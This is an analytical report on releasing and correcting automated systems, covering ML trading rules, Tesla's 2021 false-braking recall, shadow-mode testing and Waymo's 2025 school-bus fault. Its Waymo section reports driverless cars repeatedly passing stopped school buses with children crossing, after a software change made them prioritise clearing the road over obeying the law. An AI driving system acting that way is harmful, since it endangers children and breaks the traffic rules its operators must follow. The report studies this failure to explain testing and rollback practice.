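Machine learning makes it harder to say when a firm has released a new version. EU firms must retest an algorithm after any material change, and ESMA lists retraining a model among the changes after which a firm should consider retesting. A firm that retrains a model every night may therefore have to test it every night, which is feasible only if the tests are largely automatic. ESMA also warns about small recalibrations that together change how an algorithm behaves, though none seems important enough to test on its own.

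Returning to an earlier model is technically easy if the firm has kept a copy. But that model was trained on older market data and may perform badly for the same reason the firm retrained it.

Some firms now use neural networks or generative AI to produce trading signals, which a conventional algorithm turns into orders, often with no person involved. ESMA advises firms to consider the full range of possible signals when they set pre-trade limits. Simple limits are especially useful here because a check on an order's size works whether or not anyone understands why the model produced the signal. The check will not detect poor decisions in orders of ordinary size, which a firm would have to find from its trading results.

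The EU's AI Act does not currently class algorithmic trading as a high-risk use of AI, although the list of such uses is open to review every year. Most of the requirements on algorithmic trading still come from older trading rules.

### Making speed less valuable

A more radical approach is to change the market so that a lead of a few microseconds is worth nothing. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating latency arbitrage in this way would reduce the cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade immediately, by 17%.

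One such design is the frequent batch auction. The exchange collects orders for a short time, say a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price. In the earlier example, several fast traders would notice that the £10.00 offer was out of date, and their orders would land in the same auction. They would have to outbid each other, pushing the price towards £10.02, so the seller would lose very little. A firm would also have time to check its orders. A 125-microsecond check would make an order miss the auction only if the news came in the last 125 microseconds before it closed, or about one time in 800.

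The other design is a speed bump, a short delay that the exchange adds to incoming orders. It has to exempt some messages, because delaying all of them equally would not change which arrives first. The American exchange IEX holds incoming orders for 350 microseconds but updates the prices of certain waiting orders without that delay, so fast traders can't trade against them at an old price. Another version delays only orders that accept a posted price, which gives the trader who posted it time to cancel.

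With that last version, investors may try to accept a good price and find that it has gone, which makes displayed prices less reliable. If only one exchange adopted batch auctions, its trading would pause between auctions while prices moved elsewhere, and anyone trying to trade in two markets at once couldn't be sure of completing both trades. Traders might also wait until the end of each interval to use the latest information, which would bring back a smaller version of the race for speed. Exchanges that sell fast connections have little reason to change voluntarily, and the 17% estimate does not include the cost of switching.

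Batch auctions are hardly necessary for ordinary limits on price and size, which hardware can already apply in nanoseconds. They would make more difference to slower checks, such as having a second model check each order. If that took 20 milliseconds and auctions were held every 100 milliseconds, the order would miss the next auction about one time in five, whereas it would lose almost every time in today's races to trade first.

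## Tesla, October 2021: a driving release withdrawn within a day

Over a weekend in October 2021, Tesla sent new driving software to about 11,700 of its customers' cars, and some of them began braking for no reason. Tesla withdrew the software in less than a day and started sending out a corrected version the following morning.

The release was version 10.3 of Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta. Despite its name, FSD Beta did not make a car autonomous. According to The Drive's *Tesla Pulls FSD Beta Update, Issues Quick Fix After Harsh Driver Feedback*, Tesla had told California regulators that it was a Level 2 system, in which the driver remains responsible for controlling the car.

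### From release to correction

The best account is Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), which it filed with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. Tesla released the software late on Saturday 23 October to owners in a limited test programme. On Sunday morning, customers began reporting false collision warnings and unexpected emergency braking. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. It switched off collision warning and emergency braking on the other cars, returned them to an earlier version, or did both.

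By Sunday evening, engineers had reliably reproduced the fault, found its cause and written a hotfix. They tested it overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. By 29 October, all but 17 of the 11,704 cars had it.

In an amended report that December, Tesla raised the number of cars to 11,728 and said all of them had the hotfix by 12 November. It had received 39 customer reports that were or might have been about the fault. It knew of no crashes or injuries.

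Under the new software, two onboard chips could lose their connection as a parked car woke up from Sentry Mode, which watches for intruders, or Summon Standby Mode, which keeps the car ready to drive to its owner. One chip sleeps in these modes to save power. When the connection was lost, the neural networks that interpret video on that chip ran less consistently and could assign negative velocities to other vehicles. A car has to work out another vehicle's speed from how its position changes over time, so irregular processing could plausibly produce a speed in the wrong direction. The safety system then warned of a collision that was not going to happen, and sometimes braked.

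Collision warning and emergency braking also work when a person is driving, so drivers couldn't avoid the problem by leaving FSD Beta off. In one incident The Drive described, a Tesla reportedly braked, tried to steer around an object that wasn't there, and almost hit another car. The driver said the Tesla had updated overnight and that Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, was not engaged.

### Why internal testing missed it

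Tesla had planned to release 10.3 on Friday, but its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced a delay because internal testers had found that it handled some left turns at traffic lights worse than before. After the separate chip fault appeared, Musk explained the public beta by writing that "it is impossible to test all hardware configs in all conditions", according to Teixeira and Jin of Reuters.

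Hardware variety doesn't explain this fault very well, though Musk was right that no company can test everything. Tesla estimated that every recalled car had the defect, and the recall included all four of its models, built between 2017 and 2021. The fault was triggered when a car slept in a particular mode and then woke up. Engineers reproduced it within a day once they knew to look for it. A test that put a car into Sentry Mode, woke it and drove it near other vehicles might well have found the fault before release.

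Tesla has not publicly explained why it ran no such test or, if it did run one, why the test missed the fault. Haste may have contributed. Tesla released the software late on the same Saturday that Musk said engineers were still fixing the left turns, which left only hours to test the final version.

### Cancelling, reverting and switching off

Cancelling the pending installations was the easiest of Tesla's measures to justify, because it protected every car that had not yet installed the release, and the only downside for their owners was a delay in getting new features.

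Reverting the software removed the fault from cars that already had it. Musk announced a temporary return to version 10.2, but Tesla's report refers to the "nearest available version", and some owners lost FSD Beta altogether. Some effects of the fault remained after the reversion. The false warnings had lowered some drivers' safety scores, which Tesla's insurance product used in setting monthly premiums, and The Drive found that the hotfix did not appear to have restored the scores.

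Switching off collision warning and emergency braking was probably the fastest way to protect a car that had already updated, since reverting meant installing a different version. This stopped the car from braking for imaginary obstacles, but it also meant the car would not brake for a real one if the driver was looking away.

Switching off emergency braking made the cars safer only if false braking would have caused more crashes than working emergency braking would have prevented. Tesla published no estimate of either rate. It received about one report for every 300 cars, mostly from roughly a day of driving. Suppose every report involved false braking, and one false braking in 100 would have caused a crash. Leaving the system on would then have caused about one crash per 30,000 car-days, or one per car every 82 years. Switching it off would have been safer if working emergency braking prevents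 fewer crashes than that. If only one false braking in 1,000 would have caused a crash, the threshold becomes one crash per car every 820 years, and switching the system off looks much harder to defend.

Drivers also needed to know about the change, because a driver who expects the car to brake in an emergency may drive differently from one who knows it won't. The Drive reported complaints that Tesla had communicated poorly with its testers. Tesla could have messaged them through its app, but the news of the rollback came on Twitter.

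### Why the reversal was fast

The small test group limited the damage. The number of recalled cars was equal to about 1.5% of the 765,000 US Teslas that NHTSA was then investigating after a series of crashes with emergency vehicles. At the same rate, a release to 765,000 cars would have produced about 2,550 complaints instead of 39.

Tesla could have started with an even smaller group. With 1,000 cars, it would have expected about three reports over the same period, with a 96% chance of at least one. It would have had to notice those few reports among its other complaints, but it could then have stopped the release before the other 10,700 cars updated. A larger group reveals rare faults sooner. If a fault appears once in 10,000 vehicle-days, Tesla would need two and a half days to have a 95% chance of observing it with 11,704 cars, and a month with 1,000.

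The fault was also easy to notice, because a chime and an on-screen message accompanied the false braking and the driver could see at once that the road ahead was clear. The timing may have helped, since a car that updated on Saturday night could spend the night in Sentry Mode and have the fault on Sunday morning. An occasional failure to recognise a hazard would have produced far fewer complaints, because most drivers would have braked themselves without knowing that the system had missed it. Waymo later took much longer to correct a rarer fault in how its driverless cars behaved around school buses.

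Supervising drivers both detected faults and acted as the fallback. They could press the accelerator, steer or stop using the car, and then tell Tesla what had happened. Tesla's engineers could therefore switch off a safety feature and still leave someone in control, which would not be possible in a car with no driver.

Over-the-air updates, which send software to cars wirelessly, let Tesla make the correction much faster than garage visits would have. Tesla decided to call the episode a recall on Tuesday 26 October, a day after it started sending out the hotfix. It planned to post the legally required letters to owners on 28 December, more than six weeks after every car had been fixed.

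### Customers as the canary group

Tesla's customers had joined a test programme and carried out this canary release on public roads. The main danger was a rear-end collision, and it fell on the people driving behind them, who had not joined the programme, could not opt out, and had no way of knowing which cars were running test software. A faulty web page released to 1% of users mostly harms those users, but Tesla's release put part of the risk on strangers who gained nothing from the new features.

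Tesla's defence is that some faults appear only in ordinary use, and that customers drive far more than a company's own drivers can. The reporting rate partly supports this. At one report per 300 cars a day, a fleet of 100 professional test cars would have needed about nine days of normal driving for a 95% chance of finding the fault. But professionals could also have tested deliberately, by putting each car to sleep and waking it dozens of times a day, and they would have recorded every false warning. Tesla can also run some driving software silently on customers' cars before it controls anything. The defence is therefore weaker for a fault that engineers could reproduce on demand, but still reasonable for faults that need an unusual road or weather.

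Chinese officials have sided with the objectors. In April 2025, they told carmakers not to hold test events with customers before a product was final, according to a person familiar with the meeting who was quoted in Bloomberg's *China Reining In Smart Driving Tech Weeks After Fatal Crash*. Some Chinese companies had invited thousands of customers to such events. A few weeks before the meeting, three people died when a Xiaomi car crashed shortly after its driver had taken back control from the assistance system.

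### What the law means by a failed update

The main international rule on vehicle software is *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from UNECE, the United Nations body that coordinates vehicle standards. It does not apply in the United States. In the EU, it has applied since July 2022 to new models whose makers change approved features after registration, and since July 2026 to all new complete vehicles whose makers do so, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*.

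Paragraph 7.2.2.1.1 requires the manufacturer to ensure that, if an update fails or stops partway, the car can either restore the previous version or enter a safe state. The UN text defines a safe state as an operating mode without an unreasonable level of risk. An update may start only if the car has enough power to finish it and to recover if it fails.

This duty most naturally applies when the installation fails, for example because the connection drops halfway through. Tesla's update installed successfully and then made the car brake at the wrong time, so a similar rule would probably not have required Tesla to keep a way to restore the previous version.

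China has a nearly identical requirement in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *General Technical Requirements for Software Update of Vehicles* (2024), which took effect for newly approved models on 1 January 2026. The official test supports the narrow reading, because testers make an update fail during installation and then check what state the car is in. The standard also requires manufacturers to have an emergency procedure for updates and cars to get the user's confirmation before installing one.

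### Whether approval slows a rollback

Under the UN regulation, a manufacturer must check before sending each update that it is compatible with the target cars, and whether it affects any approved system or disables any function defined in law. A change to a car's settings counts as an update, so switching off emergency braking remotely would need this assessment. If a modification affects the vehicle type's technical performance, the manufacturer must notify the approval authority, which can accept the change or ask for another test report.

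A rollback should pass through this process faster than a new release because the manufacturer has already assessed the old version and must keep records of how approved systems were configured before and after each update. A hotfix is new software, so it needs a new assessment even when it is urgent.

China's rules could cause more delay. According to the law firm CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission, Recall*, a notice that two government agencies issued in February 2025 divides updates into four classes. An update that does not change the car's main technical parameters needs only a filing with the authorities. One that changes them needs a permit as well, and so does an update to autonomous driving functions. If an update corrects a defect, the manufacturer must follow the recall rules and immediately stop making and selling the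 defective cars.

CMS mentions no exemption for rollbacks. Tesla could presumably still have cancelled pending installations, since that changes nothing on any car. Reverting the software or switching off emergency braking would probably have counted as correcting a defect, and Tesla would probably have had to stop sales if new cars had the same fault. Tesla would also have needed each owner's confirmation, and any owner who ignored the request would have kept the faulty version. At 20 to 40 reports a day, a week's wait would have meant another 140 to 280 incidents that drivers reported.

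Officials may want emergency updates to be this burdensome. Xalq qəzeti's *China puts brakes on chaos in smart driving sector* cites leaked minutes of the April 2025 meeting, taken from a screenshot on social media, that call for handling such updates as recalls or production halts. That would be a large change if carmakers followed this. They had reported 4,047 over-the-air updates to the regulator by the end of 2024 but carried out only 19 over-the-air recalls that year, according to Li (2025), *两部门发文 加强智能网联汽车产品准入与召回管理*.

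Chinese regulators are concerned that carmakers use quick updates to hide defects. Ge's *China Solicits Feedback on Draft Rules for Intelligent Connected Vehicle Control* (2025) reports that draft rules from August 2025 would explicitly forbid this, along with any update that a company has not filed and thoroughly tested. In 2026 the authorities found that several carmakers had remotely restricted batteries without owners' consent, reportedly cutting driving range by more than 30%. TechNode's *China summons eight EV makers over OTA battery locking practices* (2026) reports that silent updates were banned and that two companies had withdrawn theirs and promised to restore the cars' performance. Regulators were forcing companies to reverse updates, which would have been unnecessary if owners had had the right to refuse the original change.

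An inspection campaign that began in August 2026 goes further and bars carmakers from changing technical parameters over the air once inspectors have sealed their test samples. The Next Web's *A rethink for China’s carmakers as regulators tell them to fix quality* (2026) contrasts this with the European approach, where manufacturers assess whether a change affects what the authorities approved.

Regulators can strictly control new releases and still allow fast rollback if they approve the rollback along with the release. A carmaker could name the old version in its filing and show beforehand that cars can return to it safely. Owners could agree to an emergency rollback when they accept the update. A hotfix is harder to approve in advance because nobody yet knows what it will contain, so a carmaker under such rules would have more reason to keep the old version usable while it waits for approval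 of the hotfix.

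## Running a driving system silently on cars that people drive

Customers' cars can also test driving software without letting it steer or brake. The owner drives as usual while the new version receives the car's camera images and works out what it would do. Tesla announced this kind of testing, known as shadow mode, in October 2016. Teslarati reported that new cars would log the moments when Autopilot would have acted and compare them with what happened.

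In a letter that Automotive Testing Technology International quoted in February 2018, Tesla told California's vehicle regulator that features ran "in the background without actuating vehicle controls" on hundreds of thousands of customers' cars. Tesla reported no autonomous test driving on California's public roads for 2017 and pointed instead to billions of miles of customer driving.

### What the cars record

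Tesla's cars use triggers, small programs that save a clip when something looks worth studying. A trigger might fire when the silent system would have braked but the driver did not. Engineers at other companies told 42how, a car news site, that comparing the software with the driver is only part of shadow mode, which can also check whether a new function works or has side effects.

The newsletter Dynamically Typed summarised figures that Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, gave in 2021. Tesla had 221 triggers for saving video. It went through seven rounds of running a network silently, collecting its mistakes and retraining it. The resulting dataset held a million ten-second videos, or about 2,800 hours of driving. At an average of 30 mph, that is 83,000 miles. The "billions of miles" are therefore how far the cars drove with triggers running, and Tesla kept video from only a tiny part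 of that distance.

Nearly all of this information comes from Tesla, and there is little outside evidence. In *Seeing the world in autopilot, part deux*, a thread on an owners' forum from around the release of Autopilot version 9, one participant wrote that shadow mode as Musk described it had never existed. Another replied that if the cars were recording cases where the driver and the software disagreed, as a third participant had said, that counted as shadow mode. The disagreement is partly about how much software has to run for the term to apply. A car can detect hard braking without running a second driving system, but testing a release silently requires running all of it. Tesla's published figures cover the collection of training data much better than the testing of complete releases.

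### Computing, uploading and labelling

According to Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, Tesla said at the 2019 Hot Chips conference that its driving computer had to use less than 100 watts, and each of its two chips less than 40, because it had to fit behind the glovebox of existing cars. Running one chip at 40 watts for an hour a day uses about 15 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs roughly $2 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Computing capacity is a tighter limit than electricity, because a carmaker can't add a processor to a million cars for a week's shadow test and then remove it, the way a web company can rent extra servers.

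Uploading everything would be impractical. According to Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure*, a video clip can be up to several megabytes. If 5 megabytes covered ten seconds, a million cars driving an hour a day would produce 1.8 petabytes daily, more than the 1.5-petabyte dataset of 2021. Triggers avoid most of these uploads, but they save only what an engineer thought to look for. Owners must also opt in, and a weak connection or low battery can limit what a car sends.

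Somebody then has to label the clips, which Karpathy admitted in 2019 was labour-intensive and expensive, according to The Drive's *Tesla's Autonomy Day Presentation Leaves Biggest Questions Unanswered*. At a cent each, labelling the six billion objects in the 2021 dataset by hand would have cost $60 million. Tesla combined human labellers with radar readings and with neural networks too slow to run in a car, so the actual cost was probably much lower.

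### Whether the second chip was spare

In 2019, Tesla presented the two chips as redundant. Each had its own power supply, and all the camera data went to both, according to AnandTech's *Hot Chips 31 Live Blogs*. "Any part of this could fail and the car will keep driving," Musk said, as quoted in InvestorPlace's *Tesla Autonomy Investor Day 2019*. But Tesla told the Hot Chips audience that the chips could also work separately. Running them separately gives the car more computing power, but it may leave neither chip with enough spare capacity to take over from the other.

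The best evidence of what happened later is Tesla's recall report on the false braking of October 2021. By then the car was using the chip that slept in Sentry Mode to run ordinary driver assistance, and could not safely lose contact with that chip. This doesn't prove that Tesla had given up redundancy altogether, because the other chip might still have been enough if this one had failed completely, which is easier to detect than erratic operation.

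Tesla again claims redundancy for its current computer, AI4. TeslaMagz's *Tesla AI4 Computer* describes two sides that run the same tasks, check each other's results and can take over immediately. *Tesla AI4 Chip Explained*, by the accessories seller BASENOR, traces the claim to a February 2026 post by Tesla's AI account. Neither source provides an independent test.

If the claim is right, the second chip isn't available for shadow mode either. Suppose the active system takes up 70% of each chip. The remaining capacity totals 60% of one chip, so a new version of the same size won't fit even if engineers split it between the two. Tesla can partly avoid this problem because, while the owner is steering, the computer only has to run features such as emergency braking. A robotaxi can't free up capacity this way because its active system is always driving.

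### After the first disagreement

The main weakness of shadow mode is that it records only what happens after the driver's actions, and more computing power would not fix this. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second, about 34 mph, when the silent system detects a pedestrian near the kerb and would brake, but the driver continues at the same speed. If the system had been in control and braked at 3 metres per second squared for two seconds, the car would have slowed to 9 metres per second and covered 24 metres instead of 30. After two more seconds at that lower speed, it would have been 18 metres behind its position in the recording.

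When the silent system decides to brake and the driver does not, every later frame shows what happened without braking. The camera is not where it would have been, and the people in view are reacting to a car that did not brake. If the car had slowed, the pedestrian might have crossed, or the driver behind might have run into it. The silent system's later decisions are also hard to use, because its images still come from a car that did not carry out its last decision, and it may call for braking repeatedly. Simulated trading has a similar limitation, since a simulated order never moves the price.

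The disagreement doesn't show whether the driver or the system was right, either. Braking may have been a sensible precaution even if the pedestrian stayed on the kerb. Engineers can count how often the system would have braked unnecessarily, but not how many rear-end collisions would have followed.

Shadow mode is much better at testing what a system sees and predicts than how it would drive. If the system detects an object ahead, the car soon reaches the spot and its cameras show whether anything was there. Tesla silently ran a network that predicts when another vehicle is about to cut in. Whether the vehicle does so is usually clear within seconds, and the silent prediction doesn't affect the outcome. Silent testing of a content filter also loses less information, because the filter's decision doesn't change the post.

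### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Shadow mode is an open-loop test on real roads, meaning that the system's decisions have no effect on what it sees next. In a closed-loop test, its decisions do affect what it sees next, so its mistakes carry forward and it has to recover from them. *A Needle in a Haystack* (2021), a paper on choosing test scenarios, concludes that a reliable safety assessment requires closed-loop testing.

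The two kinds of test can give opposite results. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) used nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving, to compare planners, the programs that choose a car's path. A simple learned planner scored 86 out of 100 in open loop, which tested how well it predicted the human driver's path, but 54 when it drove. A rule more than twenty years old for following the car ahead scored 38 in open loop and 77 when it drove. In one scene the rule chose a different lane from the human, so it scored badly in open loop, but it kept safely to that lane when it drove. The learned planner chose the human's lane, but its small errors built up until it left the road.

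Researchers have since developed better open-loop scores, which check whether a plan would hit something, leave the road or make too little progress, instead of only measuring its distance from the human's path. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for systems tested in both open and closed loop. Across eight systems, the ranking by a newer score closely matched the closed-loop ranking, with a correlation of 0.90. They found no significant correlation for distance alone across seven systems.

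Eight systems is a small sample, and the closed-loop test, Bench2Drive, is also flawed. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that the test's controller overrules the model and steers towards the next target point itself, so the scores may partly reflect the controller's driving.

A good ranking also doesn't show that any of the systems can drive. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on turns at junctions. For the four models with suitable open-loop scores, 86–95% of the planned turns succeeded. When the same models drove through turns in three photorealistic simulators, they passed only 9–68%, depending on model and simulator, even though the closed-loop pass mark was more lenient. The recorded human drives passed 88–100%.

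The failures mostly began with small errors inside the junction. Rotating the car by 4 degrees at the entrance, towards the model's weaker side, made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed. One model's plans strayed more than a metre from the human's path in 2–3% of frames when it planned from the human's positions, and in 12% when it planned from positions reached by its own driving. A human driver keeps correcting the car's heading, so a model running silently always plans from a corrected position. A silent test on customers' cars therefore can't show how the model would handle the results of its own errors.

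### Simulation and supervised test driving

Driverless robotaxis have no human driver to compare the software with, so a new version could only shadow the old one. Waymo (2020), Alphabet's robotaxi company, described two substitutes. It runs new software in simulations based on old driving logs, which is quick and easy to scale up. It also lets the software drive on public roads with a trained person at the wheel, and simulates only what would have happened if that person had not taken over.

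Supervised driving reverses the roles in shadow mode, so the software drives and a person takes over when necessary. Engineers can observe the results of the software's decisions for most of the drive and have to simulate only the few seconds after a takeover. They still need a model of how other drivers and pedestrians would have reacted, which Waymo acknowledged was uncertain. The company considered neither simulation nor road driving sufficient alone.

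Simulators built from recordings work best close to the recorded route. Further away, the images break down because the cameras never captured what the car would see. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) uses images prepared in advance, from positions up to two metres to either side of the human's path. Across 83 planners, its score accounted for 80% of the variation in closed-loop results, compared with 70% for the best open-loop method, and it needed a sixth as many simulated steps as closed-loop testing. However, the models that failed so many of the turns in Gao and colleagues' tests had scored well on a benchmark built this way.

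Learned world models generate the missing views. Waymo (2026) uses one to simulate what would have happened if a car had taken a different route or driven more confidently. The company says its software has driven billions of miles in virtual worlds and nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles on real roads. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) provides some evidence that such simulations match reality. The Chinese carmaker's engineers compared six versions of its driving software, and the simulator ranked them in the same order as real-vehicle tests did for dangerous lane changes and late braking. But six versions from one company can't show how well a simulator predicts rare crashes.

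Xiaomi's system uses eight graphics processors to generate the car's camera views. If each cost $2 an hour and the simulation ran in real time at 30 mph, a simulated mile would cost about 53 cents. A test driver paid $30 an hour would cost $1 a mile at the same speed, not counting the car. Skipping uneventful driving saves more. *Sim2Val* (2025) turned events from road tests into short scenarios, replaying two seconds of the recording and then simulating eight. At the same assumed rate of $16 an hour for eight processors, a thousand of these ten-second scenarios would cost about $44, while a test car might drive thousands of miles before encountering one such event.

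Tesla also uses supervised driving when it has to persuade regulators. *Article 39*, Tesla's evidence for European approval, reports that the company's engineering fleet drove 793,000 miles with the software in control and that the software caused no collisions. At $1 a mile, the drivers' wages would come to about $800,000. By the 3/*r* rule, that record is still compatible with one collision every 264,000 miles, and the drivers may have prevented some collisions.

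A large carmaker can therefore afford shadow mode. The electricity costs a few dollars per car, and even tens of millions of dollars for labelling is manageable when spread across a big fleet. The larger problem is that shadow mode can't show what happens after the software brakes, however much the company spends on it. Simulation and supervised driving provide much of that information at a reasonable price, but not for the rarest and worst outcomes. To measure those on real roads, a company would need to drive the hundreds of millions of miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated and pay hundreds of millions of dollars in wages. It might have to start again with a substantially new version of the software.

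## Waymo and school buses: a rare fault in a staged release

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Texas law requires drivers to stop and wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. A new software version had made the violations more frequent. Waymo reported no collisions, but it didn't finish correcting the fault on every car until eight weeks after the first event it traced to that version. Tesla, by contrast, had withdrawn its faulty release within a day.

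### How Waymo approves a release

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written by Waymo employees, describes how the company decides whether a new version of its driving system is safe enough to drive with nobody at the wheel. Several of the twelve criteria concern driving, such as how often the version would probably crash compared with human drivers, and how it behaves near pedestrians and cyclists. Others concern the company's work, such as whether engineers have finished analysing possible hazards. The evidence comes from simulation, test driving and the record of earlier versions on the road.

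Two of the criteria can conflict when a car meets a school bus. Waymo assesses "impeded progress" by comparing how often its cars stop improperly or delay other vehicles with target rates. It assesses "rules of the road compliance" by testing the software in sets of scenarios and, for the rules it prioritizes, comparing the predicted performance with a target. A car waiting for a school bus may delay traffic, but the law requires it to wait. A change that reduces delays to other vehicles could therefore make the software worse at waiting for school buses.

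A named owner reports on each criterion, a committee of senior managers makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board considers the twelve reports together, and no criterion formally takes priority, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments. Favarò and colleagues give no numerical targets, so outsiders can't tell how many missed school buses Waymo would have tolerated in a new version.

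The board also decides how to release the version. It can narrow the operating scope, for example by excluding dense fog. It can introduce the version in phases, across the fleet and in each city, with extra monitoring at the start. It can also cap the fleet's total miles and divide them among cities, giving fewer to those where the weather makes performance less certain.

A mileage cap means a fault will repeat fewer times while engineers look for its cause, though it doesn't reduce the number of miles needed to find the fault.

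### The August release

The main account of the fault is NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed on 10 December. The faulty version dates from 20 August 2025, and Waymo deployed it broadly in mid-September. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm. Waymo's monitoring detected this, but the company only later identified it as the first known case of the fault.

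On the same day, someone filmed a Waymo car in Atlanta driving around a stopped school bus while students were getting off. The video led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, according to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Neither document makes clear whether this was the event Waymo's monitoring had recorded.

In October, Waymo's engineers found the cause of a rise in the rate at which its cars passed school buses. On 30 October, its Field Safety Committee decided to release a hotfix. After testing it, Waymo began installing it on 5 November and finished all 3,067 cars on 17 November.

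The fault came from an old feature interacting with a new one. Waymo had already designed its software to avoid blocking what it calls priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. The August version changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive off to clear the road. Knight's Power Peg code had likewise done no harm until another change activated it. Testing the new prediction method on its own might not have revealed the problem, because a reasonable prediction can still trigger the wrong rule. The hotfix gives remaining stopped for a school bus precedence over clearing the road.

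### How long a canary would have needed

Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault, dated from 25 September to 14 November. Across 3,067 cars over those 51 days, that is about 0.00008 citations per vehicle-day, or one per car every 36 years. NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, which gives one citation per 1.2 million miles.

Waymo has not published the size of its release stages. Suppose it had given the August version to 5% of its cars, about 153, for 14 days before releasing it more widely. The expected number of citations in that group would have been 0.16, with an 85% chance of none. By the 3/*r* rule, a 95% chance of at least one citation would have taken about 255 days with that group, or about 13 days with the whole fleet. Waymo's first known event came about a week after the broad deployment.

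Citations undercount events, though. The first known event did not lead to a citation, and a ticket usually depends on a camera. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that Austin has cameras on all 519 of its school buses. Not every district does. If there were ten events for every citation, the two-week canary would have had an 81% chance of containing at least one event, and someone would still have had to notice it. Citations can also arrive late. Austin's lawyers learned of three more violations between 18 and 20 November, although the latest on their list had happened on the 14th.

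School buses also keep to certain routes and run on school days, mostly in the early morning and the afternoon. A canary group on Austin's bus routes might have found the fault in far fewer than 255 days, while a group that drove mainly at night might never have found it. Test drivers in July would have met very few school buses. The number of times a car meets a stopped school bus is a better measure of exposure than vehicle-days, and NHTSA asked Waymo for that number in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

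The hotfix causes a smaller error. Some cars had it before 14 November, so the number of cars that could still show the fault was falling. If Waymo installed it at an even pace, the true rate was about 8% higher than the estimate, which hardly changes the result.

Testing the new version on the old driving logs that Waymo uses for simulation might have revealed the fault sooner than any canary. Engineers could have spotted the mistake the first time the new version would have driven off where the old version had waited for a bus, without simulating what happened next. If the fault affected one bus encounter in 1,000, about 3,000 recorded encounters would have given a 95% chance of finding it. Waymo has not said whether it ran such a test before the August release.

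### A hotfix instead of a rollback

Waymo did not mention a rollback in the recall report. In its letter of 3 December, NHTSA asked whether Waymo had withdrawn the original version from operation, and whether the changed part was interchangeable with earlier ones. NHTSA repeated both questions in a separate investigation of a Waymo car that hit a child in Santa Monica, but the public copy of Waymo's reply leaves out the answers.

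Waymo could have had several reasons to prefer the hotfix. By 30 October, the version before the August release was more than two months old. Going back to it would have removed other improvements since then, possibly including safety fixes. Waymo might also have had to check that the old version could handle any roads or areas added since.

The older software had probably passed school buses too. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that cameras in Austin recorded 19 violations between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November. The first came within a week of school starting, when few cars, if any, could have had the new version. Education Week (2026) reported the following January that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May. A rollback would have removed only one of the reasons cars passed buses.

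Once Waymo had decided to act, a rollback would not have been much faster than the hotfix. Waymo first installed the hotfix six days after the decision. If it had instead begun a rollback immediately and taken the same 12 days to complete it, it would have finished about six days earlier. At the average rate, that would have prevented one or two citations.

A rollback would have been more useful earlier in October, before engineers had found the cause. Waymo made its decision 38 days after the first known event, long enough for about nine citations at the average rate. It did not say when it noticed the rise in violations or when it linked them to the August release, so it is hard to know how many of those days a rollback could have saved.

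The staged installation also caused trouble with the school district. On 5 November, the day installation began, Waymo sent Austin a letter about its software updates, which the district understood to mean that the updates were already in place. After recording five more violations, the district concluded in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025) that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". But all five violations happened by 14 November, and the last cars didn't receive the hotfix until 17 November, so some or all of them may have involved cars still running the old software. Waymo had good reason to install the hotfix gradually, since a hurried correction can introduce a worse fault, but it could have told the district to expect violations until installation was complete.

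### The request to stop during school hours

Waymo could also have kept its cars off the road when children were travelling. In its letter of 20 November, the district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

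Waymo refused. It said its software changes were enough and had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. It didn't publish the figures behind that comparison. It had also said that in the incidents the district identified, its cars proceeded cautiously when nobody was in their path.

The district's videos make that last claim hard to accept in full. In one, a car waited while a student crossed in front of it, then drove past the bus while the student was still in the road. The district also objected that the violations kept happening, at an average of one and a half a week. Pickford, of the district's police department, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after getting a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning".

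Every Waymo car running the same software version will keep making the same mistake until the company replaces that software. In principle, this is an advantage for Waymo, because one good update corrects thousands of cars, while a ticket can change the behaviour of only the driver who receives it. But it is a disadvantage while the update is late or doesn't work.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers is difficult to check because it depends on what share of the vehicles that met a stopped bus were Waymo's. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that the district had mailed more than 6,700 citations to drivers of all kinds since August. Waymo's 19 violations would be about 0.3% of these, so its cars did better than average only if they made up more than about 0.3% of those vehicles.

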